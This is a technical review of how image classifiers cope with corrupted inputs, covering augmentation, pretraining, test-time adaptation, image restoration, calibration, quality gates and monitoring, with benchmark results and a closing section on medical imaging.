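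ImageNet-C-bar tests what happens when the resemblance is weaker. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. The ten include bright sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, and stripes of a single frequency.

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new set. AugMix's gain over ordinary training shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3, and Patch Gaussian's from 8.8 to 1.1. Ordinary training did equally well on both sets, and five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new set isn't simply harder. Some of the shrinkage may also come from developers picking the methods and settings that scored best on ImageNet-C, which would have the same effect even if the augmentations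 looked nothing like ImageNet-C's corruptions.

The remaining gains are also uneven. With the checkerboard and one type of noise left out, Patch Gaussian's error was 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix still did modestly better, at 54.3%. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error on single-frequency stripes from 79% to 48% but barely helped with dark sparkles.

These results favour broad augmentation over narrow. Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few operations similar to a corruption helps much more than adding many dissimilar ones hurts. A wide mixture is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows which corruptions the model will face.

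### Pretraining on more photographs

The main alternative to augmentation is pretraining on a huge collection of photographs, which probably includes corrupted ones. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained this way on loosely labelled photographs. Its error was similar on both test sets, 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, and lower than in any row of the table above. But it is also a much larger network than ResNet-50 and more accurate on clean images.

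The gain is smaller between two versions of the same small network, EfficientNet-B0. The Noisy Student version, which also learned from extra photographs labelled by another network, had an error 3.6 points lower than the ordinary version's on ImageNet-C and 1.2 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar.

More than half of the benefit at large scale appears to go with higher clean accuracy. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks trained only on ImageNet. From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-base, clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0% and mCE fell from 76.7 to 53.6, or about 2.8 points for each point of accuracy. If that trend continued to DINOv3's clean accuracy of 88.4%, mCE would be about 41, but DINOv3's actual score is 19.6. By this rough estimate, 35 of the 57 points of mCE between ResNet-50 and DINOv3 go with higher clean accuracy, and the other 22 are additional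 robustness.

The same calculation for EVA-CLIP, which has nearly the same clean accuracy, gives only about 10 points of extra robustness, so the result depends on how developers pretrain the network. The estimate is also crude, because it extends a line well past the networks used to fit it and ignores network size. Part of the 22 points may come from overlap between the training data and the test corruptions, since networks that learn from unlabelled images usually train on randomly blurred and recoloured copies.

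For most teams, a strong pretrained network is still the best starting point because it makes fewer errors, whatever their cause. A small device may not be able to run one, in which case the training method matters more.

### Changing the network: Suppress and Diversify

Some methods change the network instead of the images. MaxBlur pooling smooths a network's internal feature maps before shrinking them, for the same reason that anti-aliasing smooths an image. In the AugMix comparison, it lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 73.4 and slightly improved clean accuracy. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests a transformer that processes only selected parts of an image and reports a 3% gain on natural corruptions on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

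Suppress and Diversify, published in August 2026, changes the filters in a network's first stage early in training:

1. Between early epochs, run clean images and altered copies through the first stage, and score how similar the filters' outputs are. The altered copies have changed contrast and added noise.
2. Keep the set of filters with the best score so far. The score includes a bonus that grows with time, because later filters tend to separate classes better.
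3. After five rounds, keep the most stable half of the filters. Replace the others with copies of these whose weights are shuffled and flipped or transposed.
4. Freeze these filters and train the rest of the network normally.

The network never trains on the altered images, which only help to choose filters. Choosing the filters this way adds about a third of a second to a 38-minute epoch and does not slow the finished model.

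The table gives some of the results. All scores except clean accuracy are mCE, so lower is better. ImageNet-3DCC is the test set by Kar and colleagues that accounts for depth.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 | 73.2 → 71.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% → 74.9% | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 |
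| ConvNeXt-base | 84.0% → 82.9% | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 | 53.1 → 51.8 |

ImageNet-C-bar tests unseen corruptions better than ImageNet-C, which includes noise and contrast changes similar to the alterations used to choose the filters. ResNet-50 gained 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, where ResNet-50 with AugMix got slightly worse. ConvNeXt-base kept its full gain on ImageNet-C-bar, so the method can help with new corruptions, but not reliably.

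Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to preserving "robust pathways", but their ablations, all on ResNet-18, leave this uncertain. When they kept the best-scoring filters and replaced none, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 32.9% to 33.5%. Replacing half of them with flipped copies, adding random noise to them, and mixing stable and unstable filters each gave about 35%. Repeating the method with eight random seeds gave between 34.2% and 37.6%, a wider spread than the differences between these variants. All eight runs beat ordinary training, so the gain looks real, but almost any early disturbance of the first filters may produce it. Replacing filters chosen at random would be a useful control.

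Results on real weather were also weaker. The score of Mask2Former, a segmentation network, rose from 40.8 to 47.1 on synthetically corrupted street scenes but fell from 47.1 to 46.9 on ACDC's real photographs. Of the six networks tested on ACDC, two improved by more than a point and the other four changed by 0.3 points or less.

### What robustness costs

Training a model to withstand corruption often lowers its accuracy on clean images. Suppress and Diversify lowered it by about a point for most networks. Yang and colleagues recover most of this loss by using an ordinary copy of the network for images that look clean, but the device then has to store both networks. AugMix improved clean accuracy in its original test. Combining it with style transfer lowered mCE further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%.

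Longer training can be the bigger drawback. AugMix's image operations are quick, but the consistency loss requires predictions for three images instead of one, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 180 epochs, so they needed about six times as many predictions as a common 90-epoch run. A version that needs less computation may also improve robustness less. In 90-epoch tests by Yang and colleagues, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by only 3.9 points. They used PyTorch's standard module, which alters the images but doesn't include the consistency loss, so a team that adds only this module shouldn't expect the published 12-point reduction.

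The average can also improve while performance worsens on the corruptions that matter most. With a longer, more modern training recipe, Suppress and Diversify lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 66.5 to 61.5. Corruption error fell from 81 to 55 for pixelation and from 68 to 57 for Gaussian noise, but rose from 49 to 53 for fog, from 65 to 67 for snow and from 46 to 50 for brightness. Pixelation and the three kinds of noise account for about four fifths of the average gain. A team building a camera for winter roads would probably do better without the method.

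### Choosing augmentations and keeping some corruptions unseen

The overlap problem affects how a team should divide its corruptions as well as its images. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and running the final test on another set that looks different. The four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the test corruptions to be used for tuning. A team building a road-sign classifier could proceed as follows.

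1. **Measure the starting point.** Test the strongest pretrained network that the device can run on clean images and on every corruption separately. It may already handle some of them.

2. **Remove operations that change the label.** Standard training mirrors images at random, which turns "no left turn" into "no right turn". Large shifts can push the sign out of the picture, and strong colour changes can remove the difference between two signs.

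3. **Group corruptions by appearance.** Put defocus, motion blur and overlaid shifted copies in one group, even though different code produces them. Use some groups for training, another for tuning and a last one, perhaps lens flare and lost video packets, only for the final test. The distance measure above can reveal similarities that are easy to miss, such as glass blur acting like noise.

4. **Train on the expected conditions anyway.** If the car will meet fog, training should include depth-based fog at realistic strengths. Synthetic fog then no longer counts as unseen, so test the result on real photographs of fog.

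5. **Add variety and keep clean images.** Start with a broad mixture such as AugMix, and leave about half of the images in each batch unaltered if adding noise. Expected corruptions can be a small share of the mixture.

6. **Compare candidates by condition.** Train each one with at least three random seeds, because a difference of a point may be chance. Reject a candidate that does worse in a condition where mistakes are dangerous, even if its average is better.

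7. **Run the final test once.** If the gain on the reserved corruptions is much smaller than on the tuning ones, the method mostly helps with familiar damage. Changing the augmentations in response uses up the reserved group, and the next version needs a new one.

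## Handling corrupted images during use

A camera in use will eventually deliver images that the model's training didn't prepare it for. The operator can adapt the model to the incoming images, repair each image before prediction, or have the model abstain from predicting and pass the case to a person or a fallback system.

### Replacing outdated normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using only the unlabelled images that arrive. The simplest version leaves the weights alone and updates the means and variances in the batch normalisation layers, which no longer fit once corruption has shifted the network's internal values. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mix the stored values with those of the current batch:

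$$w=\frac{N}{N+n},\qquad \mu_{\text{mix}}=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{mix}}=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the values stored from training, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are computed from the $n$ images in the batch. The weight $w$ applies to the stored values, which are treated as if they came from $N$ images.

In the earlier example, fog changes a channel's mean from 10 to 16 and its variance from 16 to 1. With $N = 16$ and a batch of 8, the stored values get two thirds of the weight, so the mixed mean is 12 and the mixed variance is 11. Two foggy values of 15 and 17 become 0.90 and 1.51, instead of 1.25 and 1.75 with the stored statistics alone. With a batch of 48, they become 0.23 and 1.15, which is closer to the −1 and 1 that the fog statistics alone would give.

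Recomputing batch normalization statistics on corrupted images lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 when the statistics came from 50,000 images with the same corruption. When combined with the stored training statistics, batches of eight gave an mCE of 65.0 and single images gave 71.4. Without the stored statistics ($N = 0$), a batch needed about eight images to match the unadapted network. The benefit adds to that of robust training, lowering the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0.

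However, the benefit disappears with large-scale pretraining. ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7, but the same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs stayed at about 51.7, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The method also doesn't apply to transformers with layer normalisation. It is therefore mainly useful for small convolutional networks, which are still common on devices with little computing power.

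### Tent: making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and adjust some of the weights. Their method rests on entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

A prediction of 60% "stop" and 40% "yield" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right, so Tent adjusts the network to lower it:

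1. Discard the stored normalisation statistics and compute new ones from the current batch.
2. Predict the class of every image in the batch.
3. Average the entropy of these predictions.
4. Calculate how the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ in each normalisation layer affect this average, and move them one small step in the direction that lowers it. They make up less than 1% of the network's weights, and the rest stay fixed.
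5. Use the adjusted network for the next batch.

Tent had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone and 50.2% for training with adversarial noise. But Tent doesn't check whether an answer is right, so if the sign in the example is really a "yield" sign, Tent still raises the 60% for "stop".

Most of the gain comes from the statistics, and its size depends heavily on the type of corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 corruptions at five severities. New statistics alone raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. With Tent, the gain was 28 points for noise but only 5 for weather. Adaptation lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. These were mostly mild changes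 in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, which updates the network only on images whose predictions are confident and differ from earlier ones. It did almost exactly as well as new statistics alone. They attribute this to its strict selection of images. The method probably made so little difference because their version skips any image whose class probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. With ten equally common classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the method would skip nearly everything after the first batch. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03, so the same limit works as intended.

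### Small batches and uneven classes

New normalisation statistics help only if the batch is a fair sample. If a batch contains only stop signs, a filter that detects red gives high values for every image. Normalisation subtracts the average of those values, which removes the best evidence that the images show stop signs. If the batch is a single image and no stored statistics are mixed in, normalisation gives each filter's output the same average whatever the image shows.

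*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Without adaptation, ResNet-50 classified 18.0% of images correctly, and ViT-Base, a transformer with layer normalisation, classified 29.9% correctly. The paper's results table also includes SAR, the method it proposes.

| Incoming images | ResNet-50, Tent | ViT-Base, Tent | ViT-Base, SAR |
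|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.1% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Sorted by class | 2.1% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 2.3% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. A car's camera operates in conditions close to those in the first two rows, because it needs an answer for each frame and may show the same sign in thirty consecutive frames. ViT-Base avoids much of this problem because its normalisation doesn't depend on the batch, but its average accuracies hide failures on individual corruptions. With images sorted by class, Tent raised ViT-Base's accuracy in fog from 47.4% to 69.3% but lowered it in snow from 15.8% to 7.7%.

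SAR skips images with high entropy and searches for weights where a small change barely affects the entropy, so that one odd image can't do much harm. It also restores the original weights if the average entropy falls too low. Processing 50,000 images took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

### Long runs and resets

Errors also build up, because each update makes the network more confident in its mistakes, which then shape the next update. Eventually the network may give the same few answers for every image, which researchers call collapse.

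Short tests can miss this collapse. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, therefore built a longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run. Every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, and one fades out in small steps while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The corruption strengths are set to keep an unadapted ResNet-50 at about the same accuracy throughout: 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium and 2% in the hard. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse, but their stream had only 256 batches, while a CCC run has about 117,000 batches of 64 images.

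Press and colleagues consider a method to have collapsed when it does worse than the unadapted network. Nearly every method they tested collapsed in some setting, including several with built-in protection against collapse. Their remedy, RDumb, adapts with a variant of Tent and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. On average, it did better than all the others. Accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images of adaptation and then slowly declined, so resetting this often loses little accuracy.

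Resets at fixed intervals can still come at the wrong moment. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb for the sharp drop in accuracy after each reset. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), Lim, Hwang and Lee instead reset the network when its predictions become concentrated in a few classes, and restore only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. They combined this with ROID, an adaptation method that continually blends the original weights back in. The table gives accuracy on CCC with ResNet-50.

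| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| ROID, fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, resets when needed | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The first five rows come from Press and colleagues and the last two from Lim and colleagues. The two teams got nearly the same results for the unadapted network and for RDumb, but not for EATA, which reached only 0.8% on the hard version in Lim and colleagues' test. New statistics never collapsed because the method starts afresh with every batch, so nothing builds up. That makes it the safest choice for a device that nobody monitors closely.

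The largest improvement is on the hard version, but Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of that version, which may have helped. Nearly four in five answers on the hard version were still wrong. A better network mattered about as much as the adaptation method. An unadapted vision transformer averaged 37.2% accuracy over the three versions, and ResNet-50 with the best method in the table averaged 38.8%. On the transformer, resets when needed averaged 47.7% and fixed resets 46.0%, so fixed resets, which are simpler, provide most of the benefit.

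### Adapting CLIP

Methods for adapting CLIP, which matches images with descriptions of the classes, have brought smaller gains. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them in a shared codebase. Some adjust weights or the wording of the descriptions, some keep a memory of earlier images, and some combine predictions for several crops of the same image. Without adaptation, the model got 66.7% right on ordinary ImageNet images and 25.5% on corrupted ones. The best method, BATCLIP, raised accuracy on corrupted images to 30.9%. Seven methods did worse than no adaptation, and two of those fell to about 4%.

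Larger models can do better. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 50.4% accuracy for an adapted ViT-L/14 version of CLIP at severity 5, the strongest level of corruption, though the model still gets about half the answers wrong.

Gains on synthetic corruption may not carry over to other changes either. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), Tent barely changed accuracy on tissue images from a different hospital (62.29%, compared with 62.31% without adaptation) and added 0.1 points on a new set of ImageNet-style photographs. These shifts involve little of the noise and blur where adaptation helps most, so the results don't show how well it would work with a bad camera. Given these results, a team should test adaptation on its own images before relying on it.

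### Removing noise, blur and haze

Repair changes the image rather than the model. Denoising can be as simple as averaging neighbouring pixels, which reduces random noise but also softens edges. Modern denoisers are networks trained on pairs of clean and noisy images, so they can smooth a plain surface while keeping the edge of a sign sharp.

Deblurring reverses the weighted averaging of pixels that caused the blur. A three-pixel horizontal blur reduces the finest stripes to a third of their strength, so deblurring has to multiply them by three, which also triples any noise at that frequency. If the blur has removed a frequency completely, multiplication can't restore it, and any detail the software fills in is a guess based on other photographs.

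Dehazing inverts the fog formula:

$$J=\frac{I-A(1-t)}{t}$$

If fog has a brightness $A$ of 230 and lets 37% of the light through ($t = 0.37$), an observed pixel value $I$ of 175 gives an original value $J$ of about 80. At 60 metres in the same fog, $t$ is only 0.05, so a rounding error of half a brightness level in $I$ becomes an error of 10 levels in $J$. Dehazing is therefore least accurate on distant signs, which need it most. $A$ and $t$ are also estimates, which can add further error.

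Niu and colleagues tested DDA, a more general repair method. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to turn a corrupted image into something closer to the training photographs. The table gives accuracy at severity 5.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, as received → repaired | ViT-Base, as received → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% → 32.1% | 9.5% → 41.3% |
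| JPEG | 31.6% → 45.3% | 47.8% → 52.6% |
| Defocus blur | 17.9% → 14.7% | 29.0% → 24.4% |
| Fog | 24.4% → 17.2% | 47.2% → 34.6% |
| Brightness | 58.9% → 52.1% | 54.7% → 50.1% |

DDA suits noisy images because it uses a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise. It also helped both networks with frosted-glass blur, but it reduced accuracy on foggy and defocused images. DDA raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 18.0% to 27.3%, but an operator who sent every image through it would gain accuracy at night and lose it in fog. DDA also took almost three seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor, which is far too long for a moving car.

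### When a better-looking image doesn't help

Restoring a corrupted image can make it look better to a person without improving the model's prediction. *Restore What Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which higher PSNR or SSIM, the usual measures of similarity to a clean image, didn't lead to better recognition. It also warns that restoring a face can distort the features that identify the person. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) describes similar cases from RestoreX-AI, a 2022 project, in which better-looking images did not improve object detection.

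For example, suppose a speed-limit sign is so blurred that its first digit could be a 3 or an 8. A restorer trained to minimise average pixel error does best by blending the two, which scores well on PSNR but is still illegible. A generative restorer draws a sharp digit. If it draws an 8 on a 30 sign, the classifier outputs "80" with high confidence, and the restored image no longer shows that the digit was unclear.

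Good evidence also supports repairing images before detection. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) trained an object detector on clean aerial images and then froze its weights. On synthetically degraded images, restoration recovered about 75% of the detection score lost to the damage. Detection also improved on real degraded images. However, a detector trained only on clean images has the most to gain from restoration, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the detector had also trained on degraded images.

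*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for large models that answer questions about images, even strong restoration networks recovered only a fraction of the lost performance and sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models did better on images that people would call degraded. Newer restorers such as SR4IR therefore learn from the recognition network's feedback as well as from comparison with the clean image.

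Teams should judge an image restorer by the accuracy of the complete system. They should run the same model on labelled images before and after repair, compare its accuracy separately for each type of corruption, and include clean images, because a restorer can damage those too. They should also keep the originals so that a person reviewing a doubtful case can see what the camera recorded.

### Calibration

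The third response, abstention, requires some estimate of when the model is likely to be wrong. The obvious candidate is its confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. A model is well calibrated if this number matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

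Expected calibration error (ECE) groups $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages these gaps, weighting each by $n_b/n$, where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin. If 600 predictions have a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another 400 have a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

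Corruption usually makes calibration worse because accuracy falls faster than confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite pictures and found that calibration error rose steeply as corruption got more severe. The best-calibrated encoder changed with the type of corruption. Swin-Tiny was best under cloud but ranked in the middle under motion blur. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three vision-language models that gave confidence estimates in words and found them overconfident on corrupted images, GPT-4V least so. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared such estimates with the models' internal probabilities and found the probabilities more informative, so a team with access to them should use them.

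Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on labelled images. A constant above 1 makes all predictions less confident. Scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if their scores don't already differ. A constant chosen on clean images may be too small for foggy ones.

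### Thresholds set on clean images

The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) shows what can happen when that threshold is set using clean images. It uses conformal prediction, which returns the set of all classes whose scores pass the threshold. On images like those used to set the threshold, this set contains the right class at a guaranteed rate. If no class passes, the set is empty and the model in effect abstains. The last column below gives the share of non-empty sets that contained the right class.

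| ImageNet-C corruption | Severity | Empty sets | Right class included, when not empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 90% |
| Fog | 3 | 14% | 73% |
| Fog | 5 | 26% | 49% |
| Contrast | 5 | 76% | 22% |
| Elastic transform | 5 | 16% | 32% |

*Predicted Class Correction* concludes that such a threshold mostly abstains on corrupted images. This was true for low contrast, but most of the remaining answers were wrong. The elastic transform is more dangerous, because the method abstained on only one image in six and missed the right class in two thirds of the rest. A team should set the threshold on labelled images that include the expected corruptions, and check the error rate among accepted images for each corruption.

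Adaptation can also make a confidence threshold useless. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), Tent raised the confidence of CLIP's wrong answers on ImageNet-C until they clustered above 95%. Tent lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident whether or not they are right. An operator who uses both adaptation and a threshold should take the confidence from an unadapted copy of the model.

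### Quality gates

A quality gate checks the image instead of the prediction. It may compute sharpness, brightness and the share of pure white or black pixels, or it may be a small network trained on images that people have labeled usable or unusable. Unlike a confidence threshold, it can catch a blurred image that the model misclassifies with high confidence. But it can't catch a sharp image of a type of sign that wasn't in the training data, and it may reject poor-quality images that the model would classify correctly. The two checks miss different problems, so it makes sense to use both.

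After rejecting an image, a system can try to replace or repair it. *Attention-Based Preprocessing Framework for Improving Rare Transient Classification* (2025) describes a quality check for telescope images of short-lived events in the sky. When a network marks an image as bad, the software looks for a good one of the same area taken close in time. If there is none, it restores the bad image using a reference image and checks the result again. A car could likewise use the sharpest of its last few camera frames.

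A hypothetical example shows how much human review a gate can require. Of 10,000 images, 5% are degraded. Without a gate, the model gets 2% of the clean images and 30% of the degraded ones wrong, making 190 + 150 = 340 mistakes, an error rate of 3.4%. A gate that rejects 80% of the degraded images and 5% of the clean ones sends 400 + 475 = 875 images to a person. On the 9,125 accepted images, the model makes about 181 mistakes on the 9,025 clean ones and 30 on the 100 degraded ones, an error rate of 2.3%.

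| Situation | Sent to a person | Error among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 3.4% |
| Gate rejects 80% of degraded, 5% of clean | 875 | 2.3% |
| Gate rejects 60% of degraded, 1% of clean | 395 | 2.6% |
| First gate, half of all images degraded | 4,250 | 6.9% |

More than half of the 875 rejected images are clean, because clean images are much more common than degraded ones. The looser gate in the third row gives about three quarters of the improvement for less than half the review work. The last row shows a foggy day, when the same gate sends almost five times as many images to a person and the model is still three times as likely to be wrong on the accepted images as on an ordinary day. The calculation assumes that degraded images that pass the gate are as hard as those it rejects. In practice they are probably milder, so the model would make fewer errors on accepted images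 than calculated.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge 10% of the degraded images and 1% of the clean ones, they add about 45 mistakes, and the whole system's error rate is about 2.6%. Whether that is worth 875 reviews depends on the costs. If a review costs 1 euro and a mistake costs 20, sending an image to a reliable reviewer saves money on average when the model's chance of being wrong is above 5%.

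When a model abstains, there also has to be another way to handle the case. A clinic that rejects an eye photograph can take another, though this takes more of the patient's time. A moving car can't wait for someone to review the image, so it has to slow down, rely on other sensors or warn the driver about poor visibility, as Tesla's cars do.

### Monitoring without labels

The foggy day in the table would go unnoticed if nobody counted the rejections. An operator rarely has labels for live images, but can log several useful figures for each camera and hour:

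- **Image measurements.** Sharpness, brightness, contrast and the share of images that the gate rejects.
- **Average entropy.** Wang and colleagues found that it rises with severity on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In an adapting model it should come from an unadapted copy, because Tent lowers entropy even while accuracy collapses.
- **Distance between stored and current normalisation statistics.** Within one kind of corruption, such as noise, Schneider and colleagues could estimate accuracy from this distance to within 1 or 2 points in the best case. Estimates based on a single example from each category were off by 5 to 15.
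- **Concentration of predictions.** Lim and colleagues average the raw class scores over a batch, turn them into probabilities and compute $\sum_c p_c\log p_c$. With ten classes this is −2.3 if all are equally likely, and −0.5 if one has 91% and the others 1% each. In their test, the measure's correlation with accuracy had a strength of 0.88.

The size of the weights is a less useful warning sign. Press and colleagues found that it grows sharply only after accuracy has collapsed.

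An alarm on the number of rejected images needs a normal range for comparison. In the invented case, the gate usually rejects 8.75% of images, or about 88 per thousand. If images were independent, this count would typically vary by chance by about 9 either way, so an alarm set at 115 would go off by chance about once in 700 batches of a thousand. It would detect a rise in the share of degraded images from 5% to about 9%. Successive frames are far from independent, so the operator should check the limit against a few weeks of past logs, comparing winter evenings with other winter evenings.

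None of these figures measures accuracy, so a person should also label a small random sample of accepted images. With 100 labels and a true error rate of 2.3%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the sample can reveal a severe drop in accuracy but not a gradual one. A thousand labels reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If only one camera is affected, someone should clean the lens or check the cable. If all cameras changed on the day of a software update, engineers should check the preprocessing first. Retraining makes sense when the new conditions will last, as with a new camera model or region, and labelled samples show that errors have risen. The rejected images are useful for retraining because people have already labelled them. But they over-represent bad conditions, so the training set also needs a random sample of accepted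 images.

An alarm that automatically resets an adapting model can be much more sensitive. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they allowed more unnecessary resets, presumably because the model needs only a short time to re-adapt after each one.

### Choosing a response

Adaptation best suits a small network with batch normalisation that meets the same strong corruption for a long time, such as noise from an ageing sensor. The first method to try is mixing new normalisation statistics with the stored ones. The operator can avoid most of the harm on mild corruptions by using the mixture only when the monitored distance is large. Weight updates such as Tent's add little further benefit and need resets and human supervision. The evidence gives little reason to adapt a large pretrained model.

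Repairing an image makes sense when the type of damage is known, the image still contains the information the model needs, and the repair improves results in tests of the complete system. Denoising meets these conditions more often than dehazing or deblurring. If the team can retrain the model, training on degraded images may bring the same improvement without the delay that repair adds.

Abstention is the only method that works when the information is gone. If snow covers a sign, neither new statistics nor a sharper image can recover it. Abstention is also the easiest method to add to a finished system, because it changes neither the model nor the image. It works well while bad images are rare, but a week of fog can produce more of them than the human reviewers can handle.

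## Healthcare: judging models on scans and photographs of uneven quality

Snow and other weather can corrupt outdoor photographs but not medical images, which have their own sources of corruption. These differ so much between kinds of medical image that a test built for chest X-rays is of little use for microscope slides.

### What goes wrong in each kind of image

Over several minutes, an MRI scanner measures how strongly different striped patterns appear in a slice of the body, and a computer adds the patterns together to form an image. If the patient moves halfway through, the early and late measurements capture the body in different positions, and faint copies of it, called ghosts, appear beside the actual anatomy. These look quite different from the motion blur in ImageNet-C, which smears a finished picture along a line. The scanner's sensitivity can also vary across the body, so the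 same tissue may look brighter on one side.

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and calculates cross-sectional images from them. A lower dose means fewer X-rays and therefore more noise, just as a photograph taken in low light is noisier. Metal implants add bright and dark streaks. Staff also choose a reconstruction setting. A sharp setting keeps fine detail along with the noise, while a smooth one reduces both, so one scan can produce two rather different images. If a model is trained on smooth images and used on sharp ones, there is a preprocessing mismatch even when the scanner is working properly.

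Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue so that cells show up under a microscope. Laboratories differ in how strongly they stain, and slides can contain air bubbles, dye deposits and out-of-focus areas. In photographs of the eye, poor lighting and movement cause dark areas and blur. The magnifier that doctors use for skin photographs can leave black corners, and the camera may print characters over the picture.

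Some ImageNet-C corruptions still apply to medical images, such as JPEG compression, pixelation and changes in brightness. But the benchmark's average score also includes frost and fog, and leaves out ghosts, streaks and stains.

### MedMNIST-C

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built a corruption test for 12 public datasets that cover nine kinds of medical image, though not MRI. They chose the corruptions separately for each dataset. Pathology slides get bubbles, stain deposits and colour changes but no added noise. Chest X-rays get four kinds of noise, and breast ultrasound gets speckle, the grain that scattered sound waves produce. Every corruption has five severity levels.

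The test uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because disease is often rare. If 90 of 100 patients are healthy, a model that labels every patient healthy has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Di Salvo and colleagues divide each network's errors by AlexNet's, as in ImageNet-C. The table gives averages over the 12 datasets.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Error relative to AlexNet |
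|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 |

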